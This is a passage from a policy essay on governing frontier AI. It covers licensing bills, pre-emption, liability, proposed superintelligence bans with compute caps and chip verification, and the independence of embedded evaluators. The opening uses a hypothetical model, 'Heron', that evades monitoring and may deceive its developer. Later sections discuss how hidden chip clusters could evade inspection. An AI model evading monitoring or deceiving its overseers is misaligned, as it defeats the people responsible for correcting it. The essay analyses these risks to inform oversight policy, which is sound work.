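| Heron evades monitoring in June | The department can test Heron and recommend ways to contain it | Commerce can suspend training if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
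| AI research starts in July | No restriction, because Heron hasn't left the company's custody | The company can go ahead unless Commerce orders a stop, and must regularly report the risks of internal use |
| Release in October | The company can go ahead if it has taken part in the programme, even if the results are bad | The company can go ahead once it publishes a risk report, unless an order is in force |

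Suppose the verifier is worried enough to contact Commerce, which on 4 July issues a provisional order against using Heron internally or releasing it. The company asks for a hearing on 14 July, the last day it can. If Commerce then takes until its 13 August deadline to decide, officials will have only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on 18 August. If they issue one on 17 August, it runs until 15 November. To keep Heron switched off after that, they must show that it still presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

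By then Heron may have behaved well in every test for five months. Commerce can't prove that Heron is dangerous, so the order lapses, even though the company can't prove that it's safe. Heron then starts work on its successor. The FRONTIER Act has delayed Heron by four and a half months, far longer than the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have, but the company gets the decision back once the government has no further evidence of danger.

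Under a law that required proof of safety, the company would have had to explain before March how it would notice if Heron were deceiving it. After the June tests, Heron would stay off until the company could show why the bad behaviour had stopped. The drawback of taking the decision away from the company is that the world might lose a useful model for years if Heron was in fact harmless.

### Federal law and state law

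Congress would also have to decide whether a federal law should pre-empt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than 50, and on licensing in particular they have a fair point. If each state could independently refuse permission, and each had a 2% chance of wrongly refusing a safe model, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A state can normally control only what happens within its borders, but a refusal by California could disrupt the whole industry.

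Opponents of pre-emption argue that states provide insurance if federal regulators are weak, slow or friendly with the companies. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. Mowshowitz would allow pre-emption for frontier AI only on the specific matters that federal law already covers.

The House sponsors' earlier discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption section has no end date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce some of the federal rules.

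The bill would also bar states from requiring a developer to obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. This appears to rule out a state licence for frontier developers, although the bill doesn't create a federal one. Congress would leave the decision with companies and prevent California from taking it away from them. If the bill overrode state law only where it imposed federal duties, a state could still require a licence until Congress did.

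Anthropic's position is somewhat unclear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company said pre-emption should be "surgical". Its leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, and the company told critics the wording was "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. A revised bill would show how much of that the company is willing to put into legal language.

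### Liability alongside a licence

A duty of care, as in the Senate negotiators' draft, would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It is flexible because Congress doesn't need to predict every danger, and a court can ask what a careful developer would have done. But if the duty stood alone, the developer would decide whether to proceed, and a court would normally judge that decision only after the harm. A company worth $500 billion also can't pay for $50 trillion of damage, so even if it were certain to be held liable, it would bear only a hundredth of the cost.

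Liability works better for smaller accidents, which a company can afford to pay for and learn from. Holding a licence shouldn't automatically exempt a company from it. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI law. He also thinks liability alone wouldn't be enough.

Companies will probably ask for protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting a licence, arguing that it's unfair to punish them for something the government approved. American law is inconsistent on this. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that federal approval of a medical device blocks many injury claims under state law, and in 2009 that approval of a drug's label generally doesn't. The drug rule looks safer for AI, because a developer will keep learning about its model after the regulator approves it, and liability gives the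 developer a reason to act on what it learns.

The FRONTIER Act gives broad immunity to the verifiers instead. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations would dare to inspect a system that could do billions of dollars of damage. But this immunity is so broad that a merely careless verifier would owe the victims nothing, even though the developer chose it and pays it. The law would have to rely on the threat of losing its licence to keep the verifier careful.

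### What it would cost smaller firms

Licensing can protect the companies it is supposed to control. If a safety case costs $20 million a year, a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would barely notice, while a start-up with $15 million couldn't afford to apply. The largest companies could then use the law to keep out competitors, and they would have the lawyers to shape its details.

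A high compute threshold prevents most of this. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million, excluding salaries. Few small firms train models on that scale. More will be able to as chips improve, which is the best reason for letting officials raise the threshold. The power to lower it as well would let them respond if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

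Small firms have more to fear from loose definitions. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use. A ten-person company that heavily adapted a published model for hospitals might have to join the federal programme or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That would be unreasonable if the changes made the model no more dangerous. A better rule would cover companies that modify a model only if they use a lot more computing power or give the model a dangerous new ability.

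The law can't exempt a company for its size alone, though. A small company that found a way to build superintelligence on a few thousand chips would endanger everyone as much as a large one. Congress could make the application cheap for a small company, for instance by using fees from the largest developers to pay for its tests, but the company would still need permission.

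## Banning superintelligence and enforcing the ban across borders

A licensing agency can approve a superintelligence project, and it can bind only the developers its own country can reach. A prohibition would bar every company, government and joint project from building superintelligence until the world had met conditions set in advance. Supporters want the ban to apply in every country.

### Two conditions for lifting a ban

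The best-known proposal, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, launched the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the end of the month, the institute's newsletter carried the headline *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

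One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says it isn't a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in the institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell is right that the conditions, like a strict licensing law, put the burden of proof on the people who want to build. But they are harder to meet than the terms of any licence, because a developer that can produce test results still can't produce the required consensus among scientists who don't work for it.

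The sentence also leaves open who would judge whether the conditions have been met. It doesn't specify whether a consensus means 70% of scientists or 95%, whether scientists on developers' payrolls count, or whether strong support in America would be enough if most Indians objected. A treaty would have to settle these points, even though a petition can leave them open. Under a ban, the decision to build superintelligence would pass to whoever certifies that the world is ready.

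### Defining something nobody has built

Lawmakers would have to define superintelligence before anyone had seen one. The Statement describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement says "most cognitive tasks", which is a much lower bar. An AI that beat every human at mathematics, programming and hacking, but not at writing novels, might be legal under the first definition and illegal under the second. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, describe systems powerful enough to "outsmart, outdo and outcompete humans and humanity".

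All of these definitions describe what a finished system can do, so an inspector could apply them only once the system existed, which may be too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts by defining superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition has the same problem, and nobody could safely test a system against it.

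Under the draft treaty, the parties must assume that a developer who exceeds the limits on computing power without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors can count chips, so the parties can enforce the rule before a dangerous system exists. However, the rule also forbids a lot of AI that would never have hurt anyone.

A ban based on a developer's stated aim would be narrower, but developers could evade it by describing their aim differently. Leahy and Alfour already complain that Anthropic's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a euphemism for superintelligence.

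### Banning it at home first

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain ban the development of superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states for a global ban. Britain's AI Security Institute currently evaluates companies' models only if the companies agree.

A British ban would cover more AI work than a ban in most other countries, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google could move the work to California, and Browne accepts that Britain can't solve the problem alone. The law would mainly be useful as a first commitment that other governments could join. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti also urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

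Leahy and Alfour agree that a country can sensibly ban superintelligence by itself, because a system that nobody controls would threaten that country's own government first. But they oppose a national ban on new datacentres, which some American campaigners want. Companies could build in the United Arab Emirates instead, or spend the money on better algorithms for the datacentres they already have. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that fall must come from better chips, but it shows how much a company could do without a new datacentre.

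They also regard chips, datacentres and today's models as "precursors" that a country needs for its army, its scientists and its economy. They would restrict these only through conditional agreements, which take effect once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to accept restrictions first and hope that others follow.

This is a sensible way to treat precursors, but it leaves a national ban with little to enforce until the international agreement is in place. An inspector may be able to recognise a forbidden project only by its chips, which the national law doesn't restrict.

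### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only when all its members agree. A technical body below the council would do the daily work. Other countries could join the treaty without getting a seat on the council, so most governments would have no vote or veto. Companies would have none either, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

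The treaty has no end date. According to the proposal, the limits could be lifted when alignment research has years of success behind it and a globally monitored project could go ahead cautiously, which could take decades.

*Training.* The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors must each approve the run in writing, at the site, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
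- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.
- Further training of a model that already exists has a lower cap of 10^23.

These limits are very low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the main cap. The FRONTIER Act's rules start at 10^26, a hundred times the main cap. People could keep using existing models, but new ones would have to be smaller than the leading models of 2024. The cap is low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

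Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared facility within 120 days. Each country would give the technical body a register of these clusters, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

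Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. The concentration of chipmaking makes this easier. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to make them. But China is developing its own supply chain, so this bottleneck may not last.

Inspectors would then have to check what the registered chips were doing. They could watch power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, or rerun some of the declared work to see if the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one. A datacentre with slow connections can serve customers but can't easily train a large model. If inspectors couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the chips would have to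 stay off.

A country that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But the council would decide by consensus, and both the United States and China would sit on it. Read literally, that rule would let either country block an inspection on its own territory.

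It is a strange weakness that the two countries able to refuse inspections are the ones whose cheating would matter most. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations against violations, and by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Refusing an inspection would also look very suspicious, though that would reveal less than the inspection itself.

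The response to a violator would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing a datacentre. It wouldn't need the council's approval first, but it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as aggression. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it could still be targeted afterwards.

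The threat of a military strike is believable against a small state with one illegal datacentre, but much less so between nuclear powers. If American missiles hit a datacentre in Inner Mongolia, China's leaders would probably be angry even if the treaty allowed the strike.

### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit of 16 chips makes sense only together with the cap on training. At 8-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second. Real training runs waste some of that, so suppose the chips achieve 50% of it. Sixteen of them then perform

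16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

Reaching 10^24 operations takes

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds,

or two years. The same cluster would reach 10^22, where supervision starts, in about a week. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the rule on supervision quite easily, but would need a lot of patience to break the cap.

A larger hidden cluster would be much faster. The table uses the same assumptions, and its last column follows MIRI's judgement of how easily governments could find each cluster.

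| H100s | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations | Could governments find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | They don't need to, as owners needn't register them |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | With difficulty |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Yes, they are very hard to hide |

A thousand hidden chips would exceed the cap of 10^24 operations within two weeks. A leading model takes well over that amount, so breaking the cap doesn't necessarily mean building something dangerous. To reach 10^26 operations, someone would have to hide a thousand chips for three years, or ten thousand for four months.

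The cap on further training is weaker. Someone could download a powerful published model and train it past the limit of 10^23 operations in about 73 days, using sixteen chips and without registering anything. The largest published models need so much memory that they would be awkward to train in a cluster that small, but smaller ones wouldn't be.

### What better algorithms do to the cap

All of these times assume that training methods don't improve. As with a licensing threshold, better methods would let developers do more within the same limit. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a training run at the cap would achieve as much in a little over four years' time as 10^26 operations do today. After five years, 16 chips could train a model in about ten months that would take them 200 years today.

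The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but to keep up, it would have to cut the cluster limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor individual computers. Progress can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven.

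Lowering the limits also takes political agreement. The head of the technical body could lower them at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A country quietly ahead in algorithms would have a good reason to withhold approval.

The draft therefore also bans research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. Scientists could still build AI for narrow purposes such as medical diagnosis. Governments would interview researchers who used to work on banned topics, keep track of their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The paper estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, so this monitoring may be feasible.

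The treaty's proponents admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This restriction is the hardest part of the treaty to accept and also the hardest to check, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. But the arithmetic supports including it, because a cap on computation alone would stop working within a few years as better algorithms reduced the computation needed.

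One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem capable enough to speed up AI research much just by running. By late 2026, models were doing a good deal of that research. A datacentre legally running a finished model could now be using it for AI research, and slow cables wouldn't prevent that. Inspectors would have to look at what the model was working on. The draft acknowledges that controls on the use of models would be more invasive, and gives this as one reason for governments to act before such models exist.

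### A cap a thousand times higher

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, published a milder proposal eight months before MIRI's. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard limits of 10^27 operations for training an AI system and 10^20 operations a second for running it. The speed limit corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s running at full capacity. It is meant to prevent systems from thinking far faster than people, which would make them hard to supervise even if they took relatively little computation to train.

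Companies would have to report any model that uses more than 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations per second. They couldn't get around the training cap by using a huge model to teach a small one, because the small model's total would include the computation that went into the huge one.

Aguirre would rely on the chips for much of the enforcement. A chip can hold a secret cryptographic key and work only if it regularly receives signed permission from a remote "governor". It can also be limited to connecting with chips on an approved list, which restricts the size of a cluster. Its response time can show roughly where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that returns a signal within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

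Under the plan, the United States would first ask companies to stop any training run above the cap, and would say that it might lift the pause if other countries didn't follow. Within about a year, American regulators would require companies to register large training runs and chipmakers to build the controls into their chips. The countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. No country could exceed the caps unless the members agreed to raise them.

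Aguirre thinks existing chips have the features needed for a first version of the controls. MIRI is more cautious, expecting that controls able to resist a determined government will take two to five years to develop, and it wants inspectors on site until then. That caution seems right for a treaty between rivals, because China would hardly trust a lock on an American chip on the strength of its American design.

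| | MIRI's draft | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | 10^24 operations | 10^27 operations |
| Oversight starts at | 10^22 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Limit on running models | None fixed, but inspectors can restrict chips | 10^20 operations a second |
| Main check | Inspectors at registered clusters | Locks inside the chips |
| Research | Bans work that advances general AI | No general ban |

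A cap a thousand times higher would leave companies much more freedom but give less protection. Aguirre says limits on computation probably wouldn't prevent AI that matches human experts, and he would control such AI with licences and strict liability. He also expects that the cap will have to be lowered as algorithms improve, and concedes that computation might eventually stop being a useful measure.

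No model had reached 10^27 training operations when he proposed that cap in March 2025. The largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold each year, so leading developers have probably reached it since. The cap was meant to leave some room for larger runs, but it would now roughly freeze them at their current size.

### Delay instead of prohibition

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project would rather slow superintelligence down than ban it. Their *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a future in which the American and Chinese governments postpone it from 2030 to 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the plan, the two countries make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and spend the extra decade solving alignment and spreading the technology's power more widely. Economic growth would still roughly double every year.

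Several companies in several countries would keep building, slowly and in view of one another. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios' *First look* that the companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, calls a joint system of AI regulation the "linchpin" of the plan.

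A slowdown is easier to win support for than a ban because companies keep their businesses, governments keep economic growth, and nobody has to argue about what counts as a scientific consensus. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." But a slowdown isn't easier to enforce. The two countries would still have to find each other's chips, and inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted research from research that was moving too fast, which is harder than enforcing a flat cap. Waiting until a set date also can't guarantee safety. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the world will need the conditions that the Statement asks for.

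Amodei's September plan has three steps, and coordination with China comes last. First, each company admits outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Amodei wants to do all this without giving up America's lead.

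This order lets democracies start without waiting for China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues, however, that risks this large cross a coalition's borders. It recommends a UN General Assembly process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

### If China cheats

Amodei's company has also made the best-known case against trusting China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party because AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens at unprecedented scale and shift the balance of power between nations. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the party knows where it is behind and is mobilising vast resources to catch up and overtake. If both countries signed a ban, the argument goes, American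 journalists and employees would expose American cheating, while China could order its engineers to keep quiet. So the United States would stop while China went on to build superintelligence.

This objection is very strong against an American pause that doesn't include China. Researchers at MIRI estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into such a pause. They don't recommend one, and neither do Leahy and Alfour. The argument is about whether countries enforcing a joint ban could catch a cheater in time.

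Anyone breaking the ban to match today's leading models would need to perform roughly 10^27 operations. That would take ten thousand hidden H100s a little over three years, and intelligence agencies can probably find a site that big. If they had only a 5% chance of finding it in any month, the chance that it would stay hidden for all 38 months would be 0.95^38, or about 14%. The project would also need some of the few hundred people who know how to build such models. Rival agencies would notice if these people vanished, and any of the recruits could defect.

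Detection is weaker against a project that doesn't copy today's methods. If Chinese researchers secretly found a way to train the same model with a hundredth of the computation, ten thousand chips would train it in under two weeks. A secret project could also start from existing models. The 14% is therefore a reasonable guess for projects that copy today's methods, but it is of little use for judging the projects that would worry an intelligence officer most.

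If the United States discovered a violation, it could start training again quickly, because under MIRI's draft it would still have its chips in monitored datacentres. That makes being cheated less disastrous, but it also makes cheating easier, since China would still have its chips too. MIRI considered destroying existing chips, which might force a cheat to spend a decade rebuilding, but didn't think it was worth losing everything else the chips can do.

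The other reply is that neither country should want to cheat. Browne argues that no state has an interest in an uncontrollable technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. Aguirre points out that if humanity loses control to AI, the Chinese Communist Party also loses control of China. Few organisations care more about control than the Party, so this may be the argument most likely to persuade Beijing.

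Self-interest will lead governments to accept a ban only if they expect to lose control of a superintelligence. A government that trusts its engineers to keep one obedient will see a ban as giving up a decisive weapon. Roussel and colleagues found much the same in their model, where states paused out of self-interest only if they thought losing control would be bad enough. Evidence of the danger could therefore do more for a treaty than another clause on inspections, because members need less verification the more they fear superintelligence.

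Even a good treaty banning superintelligence would have to work better than arms control has. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four got nuclear weapons. The world has lived with those failures, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a single superintelligence built despite a ban would kill everyone.

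### What defeated the Baruch Plan

The United States tried something similar with nuclear weapons. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines, and could inspect any country. America would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only after the system was working. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their power to veto punishments for violators.

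Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then arrange controls. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan couldn't pass the Security Council without Soviet agreement, so it failed there. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

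The plan failed largely because of the order in which it required concessions. Stalin would have had to let foreign inspectors into a closed country while the United States still had the world's only atomic bombs, and trust it to give them up later. The Americans tested two more at Bikini Atoll that July, in the middle of the talks, which must have made them harder to trust. The Soviet Union also couldn't have vetoed punishment by the Security Council, where America had more allies. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and it isn't clear that any terms would have made him stop.

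A ban on superintelligence would avoid some of these problems. Nobody has one yet, so both sides could stop at the same time, although MIRI concedes that America would give up its lead. Its draft treaty also gives China the veto that Baruch refused the Soviet Union, which makes China more likely to sign but makes the treaty harder to enforce against it. By 1946, everyone knew that an atomic bomb did what its owner wanted. If a superintelligence wouldn't, a country would gain much less by breaking the ban.

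Amodei's plan looks more like Baruch's. The democracies would coordinate, keep their lead and then invite a rival to accept limits while it is behind. The Soviet Union responded to a similar offer by catching up. Amodei could fairly reply that a lead gives democracies something to bargain with, and that waiting for China's agreement might mean never starting. But if he wants China to slow down, he will probably have to say how much of that lead he would give up in return.

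### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

No government had signed a treaty to ban superintelligence. The United States and China had agreed in 2024 to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons, and they had an official dialogue on AI. The Washington think tank IFP recommended using that dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

A MIRI paper outlines six stages between the present and a safe superintelligence. In the first, the United States and China issue joint declarations, start tracking chips and begin research on verification. They later warn each other of large training runs, and after that they negotiate a cap. By that measure, diplomacy had barely begun, while American companies were already worrying about timescales of weeks.

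Research on verification can start before governments agree on a policy. A ban, a slowdown to 2040 and Amodei's proposed coordination with China all depend on one country being able to check what another country's chips are doing. If secure controls take two to five years to develop and nobody starts until leaders are ready to sign an agreement, governments will have to rely on inspectors, cameras and spies during the years when a country would gain the most from cheating.

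## Checking that the power has moved and is not abused

A government could pass a licensing law or sign a treaty and still leave companies to decide whether to build superintelligence. Its inspectors might depend on the developer they inspect, for example, or its order to stop might arrive after the model is finished. The government could also take this power from the companies completely and then abuse it. Most of these failures show up in contracts and deadlines, so an outsider can spot them without knowing much about AI.

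### Inspectors who work inside the company

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. It can happen without bribes when officials learn the subject from the industry's engineers, start to see problems as the engineers do, and perhaps hope to work with them one day. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because most of the information it needs is inside the companies.

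Embedded evaluators could give it independent information. Under Amodei's September proposal, they would check that a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training methods as well as its finished models. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it.

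In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say that evidence had been redacted. Readers therefore learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but they couldn't check much of the reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*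 (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks.

Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September, but the pilot OpenAI announced in November offers less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of the four organisations involved. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models. OpenAI must approve each staff member, decides whether they get further access, and can request redactions. They may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, which is a large gap. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board still gets the full report.

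Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the evaluators can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried engineer probably won't talk on those terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher complaining that none of the assessors can see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

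### Why bank examiners are different

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the state requires it, and that the arrangement wouldn't work without the threat of heavy fines.

Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much from the same funders who are deeply invested in Anthropic, they aren't independent. If they earn a fifth as much while doing similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Karpf thinks the result would look less like banking supervision and more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it.

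The two men disagree less than it seems, because Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. Anthropic has also conceded Karpf's point about money. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators not depend on the company financially or operationally, and it's hard to see how Accenture meets that standard.

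METR takes no money from Anthropic, but its independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which could be worth millions of dollars. Ten million dollars of its recent funding came through a programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders hold shares in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the grantmaker intended the money for METR all along, but admits there is no proof.

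An accountant with these connections would probably have to decline the audit. But METR's published work doesn't seem to go easy on Anthropic, since it called the company's risk report far from adequate. METR's lack of power is a bigger weakness than its friendships. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on LessWrong, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023 and then seems to have had no special access for about a year. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

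Several signs would suggest that a developer has captured its inspectors. Inspectors might regularly leave to work for the developer, or the developer might remove most of their evidence or write the rules they work under. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. It is reasonable to give a company time to fix a security flaw, but the company shouldn't decide how long it gets. The clearest sign of capture is that no finding ever changes a decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence.

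A law could fix much of this if it required developers to give inspectors access, provided for the inspectors' selection, and paid them through a levy. Suppose it placed 60 inspectors in each of five developers, at $500,000 a year each. Congress might object to paying inspectors more than the president, who earns $400,000, but the total would be $150 million a year, or 0.15% of the developers' spending if each spent $20 billion. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. Barring inspectors from joining the developer for a couple of years afterwards would also help.

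Inspectors with legal authority can still miss problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners from its main federal regulator on site, and it still lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the examiners.

If a regulator approves every application, it may be captured, or developers may be applying only when they are sure to pass. To help tell which, an independent team could train a few small models with a hidden fault, submit them alongside real applications, and count how many the examiners catch. If the examiners approve four in ten of these models, the agency is a poor gatekeeper, even if it looks independent.

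### An order that arrives too late

Suppose a law requires developers to report a large training run within 30 days of starting it. The authority then has 30 days to review the report. If it objects, it needs a court order to stop the run, which takes another 45 days to get. A developer begins a 90-day run on 1 September.

- 1 September: training starts.
- 1 October: the report reaches the authority.
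- 31 October: the authority decides that the run is too dangerous and goes to court.
- 30 November: training ends, so the model now exists.
- 15 December: the court orders the developer to stop training.

The order is 15 days late even though everyone has met every deadline. The developer could have spent those days running thousands of copies of the model on research for its successor. Even if it had followed Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, the wait would have ended the day before the order.

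An order can arrive in time only if the delays total less than the length of the run, and here they total 105 days. The table shows what happens under different rules. The last column assumes the developer uses twice as many chips and finishes in 45 days.

| Rule | How much of a 90-day run is done when the order binds | How much of a 45-day run is done |
|---|---|---|
| As above | All of it, 15 days earlier | All of it, 60 days earlier |
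| Developer reports on the first day | 83% | All of it, 30 days earlier |
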